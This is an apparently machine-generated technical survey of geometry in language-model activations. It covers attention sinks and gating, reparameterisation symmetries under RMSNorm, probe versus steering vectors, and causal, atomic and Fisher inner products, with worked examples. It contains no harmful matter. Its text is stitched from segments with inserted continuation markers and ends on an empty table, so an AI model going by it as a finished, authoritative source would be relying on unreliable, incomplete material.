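A shift in the embeddings may not appear in hidden activations, because adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't change the softmax, and rare tokens seldom enter the residual stream. If the shift is largest in rare tokens, for which Adam takes larger steps, the offset in a typical text could be much smaller than the ratios suggest. Coupled Adam still scales each coordinate separately, so there is no reason to expect it to remove outlier coordinates.

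Existing checkpoints offer weaker support for the role of token frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far each token's embedding moved from its average position after the early phase of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the correlation between this distance and the logarithm of a token's frequency was about −0.5, so rare tokens tended to move more. In two EuroBERT models it was −0.2 and 0.1. The negative correlations are consistent with Adam taking larger steps for rare tokens. They could also arise because frequent tokens have shorter vectors, as earlier work found, and shorter vectors would tend to move smaller distances even with the same relative movement.

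### Removing attention sinks

Softmax-1 is one way to let an attention head contribute nothing. Another is a gate, which multiplies the head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models of 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, with different gates. For each, they measured the largest activation value in a layer, averaged over layers, and the share of attention on the first token:

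| Gate | Largest activation | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| On each coordinate of a head's output | 94 | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 98 | 7.3% |
| On each coordinate, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 125 | 29.7% |
| Learned constants that ignore the input | 471 | 36.4% |
| On each coordinate, limited to 0.5–1 | 892 | 45.1% |

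The gate with one number per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, so extra capacity can't explain its effect. It seems to work because it can switch a head almost completely off depending on the current token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that gates that depend on the current hidden activation removed both sinks and massive values, while fixed gates and gates based only on position or token identity did not remove the sinks.

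Gating the value vectors reduces the largest activation by 88% but leaves almost two thirds of the attention on the first token. In the GPT-2 models, softmax-1 removes this attention sink but leaves the outliers at later positions. Sinks and outlier values are therefore at least partly separate, so success in removing one is poor evidence about the other.

Sinks could in principle contribute to the direction that activations from different texts share. The start marker's activation is the same in every text, so its value vector v is too. A head that puts a weight of 0.47 on the marker at some position adds 0.47v to its output there, regardless of the text. If v is not close to zero, this adds a common vector to activations from unrelated texts, and gating would reduce it.

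Kim, Shin and Park (2026) come closest to examining this in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. They compared the output of attention before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters, using 16 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens. For each layer, they computed the covariance between token positions and added up the eigenvalues above (1 + √(T/D))², the largest eigenvalue expected from pure noise with T positions and D coordinates. For example, this threshold is 2.25 with 512 positions and 2,048 coordinates.

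After the gate, less of the variance lay above the threshold and the effective number of directions was higher. Directions aligned with the sink kept 74% of their covariance, compared with 95% for directions with little alignment. When Kim and colleagues replaced each head's gate values with their average over coordinates, the two groups kept 96% and 99%, so the effect depends on the gate having different values for different coordinates.

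However, Kim and colleagues subtracted each coordinate's mean over the passage before computing these spectra. This removes any vector that the sink adds equally to every position, so the spectra describe how positions within a text differ in their use of the sink, not offsets between texts. They also describe the output of attention before it is added to the residual stream. In a comparison across training, the first token came to dominate the representations in ungated models, but much less so in gated ones.

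### From small models to large ones

In the GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam and ordinary softmax, outliers got worse with size. Kurtosis outside the first position was 78 at 60 million parameters, 142 at 130 million, 162 at 350 million and 352 at 1.4 billion. OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together kept it between 3 and 7 at every size. But Kaul and colleagues tested each change separately only in models of up to 130 million parameters. Direct comparisons of Adam with SGD also stop at that size, presumably because SGD needs many more steps.

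Gating has the best evidence at scale. Besides the 15-billion-parameter models, Qiu and colleagues found no sinks in a gated 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Kim and colleagues note that the production model Qwen3-Next uses gating. Coupled Adam has less effect at larger scale. It cuts the mean-norm ratio by a factor of 27 in the smallest model trained on 20 billion tokens, but only by a factor of 3 in the largest one trained on 210 billion.

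The main results of these optimiser and gating experiments don't include the average cosine between hidden activations, so there is no such trend to extrapolate for it. Existing measurements suggest that neither Adam nor attention sinks fully explain its size. Llama and Pythia were both trained with versions of Adam, and Kaul and colleagues report that the first token receives the most attention in up to 98% of cases in Llama models. Yet the average cosine is only 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. A direct test would run the same set of unrelated prompts through a gated model and its ungated counterpart and compare the angles between their last-token activations. Qiu and colleagues have released their gated models, so much of the training needed for this test is already done.

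## Does a model's behaviour fix the angles between its activations?

Two simple networks can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different angles between their activations. This matters when comparing the angles in a gated model with those in an ungated one.

Suppose one layer produces an activation h and the next layer computes Wh. If we replace h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, the next layer still computes WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. But the inner product of two activations u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀAᵀAv, so the angles are now those under the metric matrix AᵀA. Every metric matrix can be written as AᵀA for some invertible A, so rewriting the network can have the same effect on the angles as choosing any new inner product.

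In this example, A stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second activation | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Weights | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Outputs | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Angle between activations | 90° | 36.9° |

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied this rewrite to two trained networks. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.133 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the average change was 0.050.

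Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each activation before and after the rewrite. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that ratio share about 8.4 members, so about 16% of each list was new, rather than the roughly 28% Cain concludes. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of the activations in the CIFAR-10 network got a different nearest neighbour.

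Neither network is a language model, and Cain notes that residual connections and normalisation layers may restrict the freedom.

### What normalisation allows

In both of Cain's networks, a linear classifier takes the activation directly as input, but in most current language models each block first normalises the residual stream. Stretching the activation space unevenly changes RMSNorm's divisor, |h|/√d, by different factors for different activations.

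If we add a third activation, (1, 0), to the example, RMSNorm turns the original activations into (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1.41, 0), and the weights (3, 2) give outputs of 5, 1 and 4.24. RMSNorm turns the stretched activations into (1.34, 0.45), (1.34, −0.45) and (1.41, 0). Only the weights (2.24, 4.47) reproduce the first two outputs, and they give 3.16 for the third instead of 4.24.

The general condition is just as strict. Without its learned scales, RMSNorm is N(h) = √d·h/|h|. The weights that read the stream can compensate for A only if some fixed matrix B satisfies N(Ah) = B N(h) for every h. Then Bh = (|h|/|Ah|)·Ah, so A⁻¹B turns every vector into a multiple of itself. A matrix can do that only if it multiplies all vectors by the same number c. Therefore |Ah| = |h|/c for every h, so A is a rotation or reflection combined with one overall change of scale, which preserves every angle.

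Published rewrites match this result. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that multiplying the stream by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) leaves the output of an RMSNorm transformer unchanged if the embedding, every block and the unembedding all use the same matrix. This lets them compress models by rotating the stream onto its principal directions and deleting the least important ones. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) add a single positive scale factor shared by all layers.

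Both groups first move RMSNorm's learned scales into the neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the scales stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only orthogonal maps still permitted are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. In tests on seven models, permitted changes altered the output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm doesn't permit it, altered them by 105.8.

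No exact rewrite of this kind can therefore turn the 78° measured in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses RMSNorm, into 90°. In high dimensions, though, other matrices can come close to an exact rewrite. Suppose activations in 2,304 dimensions spread evenly over all directions, and A doubles half of the coordinates. The ratio |Ah|/|h| then typically varies by only about 0.9% between activations, so a constant correction to the weights almost compensates for the change in length. Yet the angle between two activations that agree in the doubled coordinates and are orthogonal in the others falls from 60° to 37°. Much of the length of real activations lies in a few directions, which should make the ratio vary more, and small errors could build up over the layers. Experiments would be needed to show how much distortion a trained model tolerates.

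In a LayerNorm model, adding the same offset to every coordinate of an activation also has exactly no effect on later blocks, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates. For example, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) are orthogonal. Adding 1 to every coordinate gives (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 0), which are 48° apart, but LayerNorm's output is the same. If the activations have an average cosine of 0.2 and each one's coordinates average zero, adding an offset vector √3 times as long as the activations would raise the average cosine to 0.8 without changing any prediction. Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm by removing such offsets from the embeddings and from everything the blocks add to the residual stream.

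Pythia's average cosine of 0.8 could come partly from an offset shared by all coordinates of an activation, which LayerNorm removes. Subtracting each activation's own coordinate mean before computing the cosines would show how much this offset contributes. It can't be the main cause in GPT-2's last layer, because three of the 768 coordinates account for 97% of the average cosine there.

Rewrites that change the architecture can transform the activations in more ways. Ashkboos and colleagues give each block its own rotation by inserting a matrix into the skip connections. This can change angles between activations from different layers, but not from the same layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) doubles the stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards, which requires an extra scale factor on a skip connection, and reports that no output score changes by more than 0.000014. A general matrix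 A would require the normalisation step to divide by √(hᵀSh), where S = (AAᵀ)⁻¹, instead of by the ordinary length.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) states that applying any invertible map to a hidden layer leaves a language model's predictions unchanged if later computation compensates. This is true of the function the model computes, but an ordinary RMSNorm transformer can't compensate for most such maps.

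### The last layer

The vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies can be changed much more freely than the residual stream it comes from. We can multiply the learned scales of the final RMSNorm by any nonzero factors and leave the model's output unchanged if we divide the matching columns of the unembedding matrix by the same factors. If we also rotate the stream by Q, the final vectors have inner products uᵀQᵀD²Qv, where u and v are the original normalised activations and D is the diagonal matrix of new scales. Every metric matrix has the form QᵀD²Q, so these angles can change as freely as those in Cain's networks without changing the architecture. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about whitening.

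This rewrite requires separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because putting the new scales into a shared matrix would also change the model's input. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B have separate matrices, so the last-layer cosines that Schulte and Rügamer recorded after the final normalisation are arbitrary in a way that those from earlier layers are not.

By contrast, the outputs do determine the angles just before the learned scales. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies models that have the same next-token probabilities. If two such models have equal dimension, an invertible linear map connects their final activations, provided that the activations and the differences between unembedding vectors each span the whole space. The map keeps parallel differences parallel, such as those between "easy" and "easiest" and between "lucky" and "luckiest", but it can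 change angles. Normalisation, which the paper's setting doesn't include, gives all the vectors the same length. A linear map that preserves the length of enough different vectors must be a rotation or reflection, so the angles are the same in both models.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this constraint to recover an unembedding matrix from a model's outputs, up to an orthogonal matrix. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) similarly recovers the output layer of a model with 1 million parameters and 64 dimensions. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the dimension, so a model with 2,304 dimensions would take about two billion times as long.

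The argument doesn't extend to the middle layers, because two networks could produce the same outputs through different intermediate calculations. The results on rotations cover only changes of coordinates within one network.

### Queries and keys

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any invertible linear map is again allowed inside an attention head. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by (Λ⁻¹)ᵀ preserves every dot product between a query and a key and does not affect the residual stream. If the activations in the first example are keys and the weights are a query, the scores stay at 5 and 1, but the angle between the keys falls from 90° to 36.9°.

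Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rewrite then has to commute with these rotations. It can still rotate and stretch each pair by a different amount, and unequal stretches change the cosines.

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosines with one another. Two versions of a model with identical outputs could delete different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method works, but they question explanations of its success that rely on these cosines. As an alternative, they propose measuring the distance between two keys by

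(k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂)

where Ω is the second-moment matrix of the queries. This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. A rewrite changes Ω and the keys in opposite ways, so the distance is the same in every version of the model.

### Displacements and probe weights

Yao and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of vector that researchers often treat as interchangeable. A displacement, such as the difference between two average activations, is added to an activation. The weights w of a linear probe turn an activation h into a score w·h, for example to predict whether a text is in French. If h becomes Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, but the probe weights have to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores.

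Suppose v and w are both (1, 1), and A again stretches the first coordinate by 3. Then v becomes (3, 1) and w becomes (1/3, 1). Their dot product stays 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6 and the angle between them grows from 0° to 53°.

In every version, the dot product of v and w is the amount by which adding v raises the probe's score. The cosine also depends on the lengths of v and w, which the rewrite changes in different ways. A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that they capture different concepts, unless there is a good reason to use a particular inner product. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probe weights into displacements that is consistent under all invertible maps is the trivial one that sends everything to zero.

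In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, only rotations, reflections and overall scaling leave behaviour exactly unchanged when the weights are adjusted to match, so the cosine between two activations is the same in every equivalent version of the model. The effect of using probe weights as a steering vector still depends on the scale. If activations become 10 times as long, the displacements between them grow tenfold while probe weights shrink tenfold. Adding the probe weights then needs a coefficient 100 times as large to have the same effect.

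### One trained network among many

One could reply that researchers study a particular trained network, whose angles are definite even if equivalent networks have different ones. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that the angles are facts about that network's weights and the training that produced them. Generalising from them requires showing that they are stable across training runs.

The available comparisons suggest that the geometry is partly stable across models. Picozzi ranked pairs of texts from nearest to farthest in each of ten independently trained models and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.62 for middle-layer activations and 0.88 for predicted probability distributions. The geometry that training produces is evidently not random, but activations vary more between models than outputs do.

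Sweeney fitted maps between the activations of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately. On held-out text, an orthogonal map explained 15% of the variance and a general linear map explained 47%. Part of this gap may exist because an orthogonal map can't rescale the activations. The two models also don't compute the same function. Still, the result suggests that angles in one of these models poorly predict angles in the other.

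Training may also favour one geometry among those that give the same predictions. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal, and only part of their argument depends on the ordinary dot product. They first prove, under idealised assumptions, that the unembedding difference for one concept has a dot product of zero with the activation difference for an independent concept. This is true in every equivalent version of the model, because unembedding vectors act on activations as probe weights do. They then show that gradient descent turns the unembedding and activation differences for the same concept towards each other. If the two line up, the unembedding differences of independent concepts are also orthogonal.

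This alignment depends on the coordinates in which gradient descent runs. Take an activation difference f, an unembedding difference g and the loss exp(−f·g). Each step adds a multiple of g to f and a multiple of f to g. Starting from f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), both turn towards (1, 1). If we first stretch the activations' first coordinate by 3, f starts at (3, 0) and g still starts at (0, 1), so both turn towards (3, 1). In the original coordinates, f then turns towards (1, 1) and g towards (9, 1), which are 39° apart. Gradient descent thus aligns f and g under the ordinary dot product of the coordinates it uses, so equivalent starting points lead to different geometries.

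In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between activation differences and unembedding differences for the same concept. In Llama 2 7B, the difference between activations for French and Spanish sentences aligned best with the unembedding differences for related token concepts, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Their proof of alignment covers only a simplified part of the loss, and they note that the conditions for orthogonality can fail in language models. The results give some support to using the ordinary dot product to compare differences between last-layer vectors.

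### Many inner products pass the test

Where the angles are arbitrary, we can look for an inner product that gives the same result in every equivalent version, and such inner products are easy to construct. Let M be the second-moment matrix of a reference sample. When A changes the activations, M becomes AMAᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ(AMAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀM⁻¹v

Cain suggests whitening, a correction of this kind, as a standard choice of coordinates.

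The angle still depends on the reference sample. For u = (2, 1) and v = (2, −1), if M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0 and the angle is 90°. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 4 instead, the inner product is 4 − 1/4 = 3.75 and the angle is 28°. Each angle is the same across all equivalent networks, and so is the angle under any positively weighted sum of the two inverse matrices.

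In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the ordinary dot product also passes this test, apart from an overall scale that doesn't affect angles, so symmetry gives no reason to replace it there. Elsewhere, symmetry can show that an angle is arbitrary, but it doesn't determine which inner product to use instead. An inner product built from unembedding vectors, hidden activations or output probabilities needs a further justification, such as the one Yao and colleagues give when they measure the distance between keys by its effect on attention scores.

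## Three corrected inner products and their derivations

Many inner products are invariant under rewriting, so each proposal adds its own requirement. The causal inner product makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. The atomic inner product does the same for the building blocks of activations. The pullback Fisher metric measures how much a change in an activation alters the model's predictions.

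### Concepts that vary independently

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed into both languages at once.

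Suppose a model has only four words, with the unembedding vectors (4, 1) for "king", (2, −1) for "queen", (−2, 1) for "roi" and (−4, −1) for "reine". Going from French to English adds (6, 0) for either gender, and going from female to male adds (2, 2) in either language. These differences are the unembedding directions of the two concepts. The ordinary angle between them is 45°, even though the concepts are separable.

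A causal inner product is any product uᵀMv that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. It also links these directions to changes in the final activation h. By the softmax formula, the log of the ratio of the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is the dot product of h with (2, 2). To make male words more likely without affecting the choice of language, we have to add a vector to h whose dot product is positive with (2, 2) and zero with (6, 0), such as (0, 1). Adding the unembedding direction (1, 1) would also favour English, because it raises the scores of "king" and "queen" by 5 and 1 and lowers those of "roi" and "reine" by 1 and 5.

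In general, let b₁ and b₂ be the unembedding directions of two separable concepts, so b₁ᵀMb₂ = 0. Then the dot product of Mb₁ is zero with b₂ and positive with b₁, as required. Park and colleagues prove that Mb₁ is the only such direction if b₁ and the directions of d − 1 concepts separable from it form a basis. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can convert probe weights into displacements. The two results are compatible because rewriting the model changes M, so multiplying by M isn't a fixed rule.

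### From separable concepts to a covariance matrix

Finding M directly would require knowing the directions of very many concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, if we draw a token uniformly at random, knowing that it is French should barely help us predict its gender. Correlations in ordinary text, such as French texts being more often about men, don't violate this assumption.

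Let w be the unembedding vector of the random token and Γ the covariance matrix of these vectors. The assumption is that (Mb₁)·w and (Mb₂)·w are uncorrelated, or b₁ᵀMΓMb₂ = 0. Now take d mutually separable concepts, scale their directions to length 1 under M, and make them the columns of a matrix B. Then

BᵀMB = I and BᵀMΓMB = Λ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The first equation gives M = (BBᵀ)⁻¹. Substituting this into the second gives Γ = BΛBᵀ, and therefore BᵀΓ⁻¹B = Λ⁻¹. This matrix is diagonal too, so Γ⁻¹ makes all d concepts orthogonal whatever the values in Λ.

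Γ⁻¹ is one of many matrices that do this. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 equations on the d(d + 1)/2 free entries of M, which leaves d free choices, one for the relative length of each concept. Park and colleagues set Λ = I, which gives M = Γ⁻¹, and say that they have no principle for this choice. This choice amounts to assuming that every concept, once scaled to length 1, varies equally across the vocabulary.

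This extra assumption changes the angles between vectors that combine the d concepts, though not the angles between the concepts themselves. In the four-word model, Γ has rows (10, 1) and (1, 1), and under Γ⁻¹ the directions (6, 0) and (2, 2) are orthogonal and equally long. "King" and "queen", which share a language and differ in gender, are then 90° apart. Making the language direction twice as long as the gender direction keeps the two concepts orthogonal but reduces the angle between "king" and "queen" to 53°.

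Park and colleagues estimated the directions of 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. Under Γ⁻¹, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and many of the exceptions made sense. For example, the directions for different verb forms overlapped with each other, and the direction for capitalisation overlapped with those for switches between languages with different capitalisation rules. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well, except that the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts.

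In the original Gemma 2B, the ordinary product failed while Γ⁻¹ still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin may be meaningful in Gemma because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting one word vector from another cancels any common offset. The argument from rewriting would also suggest the opposite contrast between Gemma and Llama 2. Llama 2 has separate matrices, so its last-layer geometry is arbitrary, whereas Gemma's shared matrix removes much of that freedom.

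Park and colleagues also checked the assumption about the vocabulary. For male-to-female and English-to-French, they found that (Mb₁)·w and (Mb₂)·w are uncorrelated across the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2. But with M = Γ⁻¹, the covariance of these two quantities is b₁ᵀΓ⁻¹ΓΓ⁻¹b₂ = b₁ᵀΓ⁻¹b₂, which is the causal inner product itself. The check therefore repeats the orthogonality result and isn't independent evidence for it.

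### The causal product for activations

The causal inner product uses the matrix Γ⁻¹ for differences between unembedding vectors and Γ for activations. If we replace every unembedding vector w by Γ^(−1/2)w and every final activation h by Γ^(1/2)h, all scores stay the same and the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product in the new coordinates. For two activations u and v in the original coordinates, it is uᵀΓv. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a shared space of this kind for words and contexts.

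The product uᵀΓv is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that u and v cause. In the four-word model, (1, −1) changes only the language and (0, 1) changes only the gender, and the two vectors are orthogonal under Γ. Mistakenly using Γ⁻¹ instead would give an angle of 165° between them. Park and colleagues work only with the final activation and leave intermediate layers to future work.

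### Categories and hierarchies

A later extension covers nested categories, such as mammals within animals. It first centres and whitens the unembedding vectors, replacing w by Γ^(−1/2)(w − w̄), where w̄ is their mean. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Language Representations Interact* that after centring, words outside a category have a dot product of roughly zero with the category's vector.

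In this space, a category's vector should be orthogonal to the difference between a subcategory's vector and the category's vector. The forum post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* gives the example that the animal vector is orthogonal to mammal − animal. This follows if the mammal and animal vectors have the same component along the animal direction. For example, if animal is (2, 0) and mammal is (2, 1), their difference (0, 1) is orthogonal to (2, 0), but the two category vectors are only 27° apart. Under the theory, a small angle between a category and its subcategory is therefore expected and doesn't need correcting.

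Marinov and colleagues applied this to English, German, Dutch and Swedish in three models. The four languages formed a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to the direction for Germanic languages in general. The tetrahedron is weak evidence, because any four points form one unless they lie in a plane. The orthogonality is more relevant, but they caution that whitening in a high-dimensional space can by itself make directions nearly orthogonal. They therefore focus on which pairs of concepts have angles that deviate from 90°, and find that the deviations follow known relationships between languages.

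### Atoms and their inner product

Hu and colleagues wanted an inner product for the activations at every layer. They write each activation as m = Dδ, where the columns d₁, …, d_n of D are basic units called atoms, and δ holds their non-negative weights in that activation. To detect or change one atom without interference from the others, they define an atomic inner product as any product uᵀSv with d_iᵀSd_j = 0 for every two different atoms.

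They also argue that the freedom to rewrite the last layer with any invertible matrix extends to all hidden activations. RMSNorm rules this out for the residual stream of Llama and Gemma models, so the argument doesn't show that these models need a new inner product. The definition of atoms doesn't depend on this argument.

To derive a formula, Hu and colleagues assume that all atoms have the same length c under S, since the theory gives no reason to treat any atom differently. Orthogonality and equal lengths together give

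DᵀSD = c²I

The right-hand side has rank n, while the rank of the left-hand side can't exceed d, so there are at most d atoms. If the atoms also span the whole space, n equals d and D is invertible. Multiplying by the inverses of Dᵀ and D then gives S = c²(Dᵀ)⁻¹D⁻¹ = c²(DDᵀ)⁻¹. The constant c doesn't affect angles, so Hu and colleagues drop it and use (DDᵀ)⁻¹.

This makes the atoms orthogonal, but not the activations. If the weights are non-negative, activations that share an atom are still less than 90° apart, and no pair is more than 90° apart. This doesn't match the distribution of angles centred on 90° that Hu and colleagues report after their correction.

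### More atoms than dimensions

A limit of d atoms is too strict for a language model, so Hu and colleagues require atoms to be only approximately orthogonal and allow many more atoms than dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, they use 36,864 atoms, four for each of the 9,216 coordinates inside the model's feed-forward blocks. They keep (DDᵀ)⁻¹ as the metric matrix, although its derivation required n = d.

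The inner products between all atoms now form the n × n matrix

P = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D

P is a projection, because the DDᵀ in the middle of P² cancels one of the two inverses and leaves P. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the atoms, and they sum to the trace of (DDᵀ)⁻¹DDᵀ, which is d. The average squared length is therefore d/n, or ¼ with four atoms per dimension. The atoms can all have length 1 only if n = d.

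The atoms may also have different lengths. For example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and a second copy of (0, 1) have squared lengths 1, ½ and ½. The formula shortens atoms that share a direction with others, which contradicts the assumption that all atoms have the same length.

This matters for three of the paper's theorems, whose proofs take the diagonal of P to be 1. One concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that translate an activation into a long list of mostly zero weights and then reconstruct the activation from it. According to the theorem, an autoencoder with encoder Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹, decoder D and a suitable threshold recovers every activation exactly. But if three atoms in two dimensions lie at 120° to each other and the activation equals the first atom, the encoder gives the weights ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. A threshold that removes the last two leaves ⅔ of the original activation. With four atoms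 per dimension, about a quarter would typically remain.

Dividing each encoder output by the squared length of its atom fixes the scale, and in the example it restores the weight of 1. Hu and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they measure angles between atoms, but not in their proofs. Even after this division, the weight of each atom includes interference from the other atoms in the same activation. Hu and colleagues argue that this interference averages to zero, but individual reconstructions can still be inexact. Their trained autoencoders nevertheless reconstruct activations well enough to account for 99.9% of the variance, presumably because they can learn suitable scales during training.

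In practice, Hu and colleagues calculate the metric matrix before they know the atoms, by using the second-moment matrix of a reference sample in place of DDᵀ. This requires a further assumption about how often atoms occur together.

### A forerunner in knowledge editing

The same team reached a similar inner product by a different route. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, studied why models deteriorate after many edits to the facts they store. Editing methods such as ROME treat the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory that maps a key k, such as the block's inner activation for a person's name, to a value Wk. To change the value for one key k_e to v_e, they add a correction to W that disturbs a sample of other keys as little as possible. If R is the sum of kkᵀ over that sample, the edit changes the value for another key k by

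[k_eᵀR⁻¹k / k_eᵀR⁻¹k_e] (v_e − Wk_e)

The edit therefore leaves k unaffected exactly when k and k_e are orthogonal under R⁻¹. So the whitened inner product measures the side effects of an edit, but only for this editing rule and for activations inside the feed-forward block, not the residual stream.

The 2024 paper calculated the bracketed factor for pairs from 128 entities in 11 models. Most values were close to 0, with a long tail of larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models store knowledge in superposition. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the whitened angles were concentrated around 90°, while the raw angles were not.

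Some of the large values may result from names sharing a last token rather than from related knowledge. In the first layer of GPT-J, the factor was 1.00 for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", and also for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The names in each pair end in the same characters. GPT-J's first feed-forward block runs in parallel with attention and receives only the current token, so two names with the same last token have identical activations there.

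### The effect of a change on the output

The pullback Fisher metric measures a small change δ in an activation by how much δ changes the predicted probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It requires no assumptions about concepts or atoms.

At the last layer, adding δ changes the score of token j by s_j = w_j·δ. With p_j as the original probability of token j, the softmax formula gives a divergence of exactly

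log Σ p_j exp(s_j) − Σ p_j s_j

For small changes, exp(s) is approximately 1 + s + s²/2, and log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

½ [Σ p_j s_j² − (Σ p_j s_j)²]

This is half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It equals ½δᵀHδ, where H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the same weights. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the equivalent formula H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors.

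At an earlier layer, δ first passes through the remaining layers. For small changes, it alters the final activation by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. Substituting Jδ for δ gives a divergence of ½δᵀGδ with

G = JᵀHJ

*FishBack* (2026) calls G the pullback Fisher metric and notes that it is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which some training methods use to measure curvature. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) studies the related geometry of the softmax layer but leaves the earlier layers to future work.

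If the model gives every token equal probability, H is the ordinary covariance matrix Γ of the unembedding vectors. The Fisher and causal products are therefore the same for final activations in this case.

### Why the Fisher metric varies and can be degenerate

Both H and J depend on the activation, so the inner product differs from point to point. It is well suited to comparing two small changes to the same activation, such as two candidate steering vectors. But the angle between activations from two unrelated texts is not well defined, because each text has its own G and there is no reason to prefer either.

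A single G can also be misleading for larger changes. In the four-word model, the activation (1, −1) gives English words a combined probability of 99.8%. Moving it to (0, 0), where all four words are equally likely, produces a divergence of 0.68, but ½δᵀGδ predicts only 0.04. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) applies the metric to the input embeddings of prompts and compares three ways to define the distance between two prompts: using the metric at one prompt, averaging the results at both, or adding up small steps along the straight line between them.

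G can also be degenerate, meaning that some non-zero changes have length 0 and so no defined angle. Cavanagh and colleagues show this for prompts. A change in a prompt of n tokens affects the next prediction only through one final activation of d coordinates, so at least (n − 1)d of the prompt's nd dimensions have no effect to first order. For a single hidden activation, the clearest case is just before the final RMSNorm. Making the activation slightly longer changes nothing after normalisation, so the activation has essentially zero length under its own G.

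Other directions have nearly zero length. When the model is almost certain of the next token, H is close to zero and small changes in any direction have little effect. Cavanagh and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who measured the metric on hidden activations in GPT-2 and found that its effective dimension is only a few percent of the full space's.

### One pair under all three products

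This example compares u = (2, −1) and v = (2, −3), two changes to the activation (1, −1) in the four-word model. Both raise the scores of English words, but u favours male words and v favours female ones. Suppose the model's atoms are (2, −2) for English and (0, 1) for male. The last column gives the lengths of the changes (1, −1), which affects only language, and (0, 1), which affects only gender.

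| Inner product | Rows of the metric matrix | Angle between u and v | Lengths: language, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
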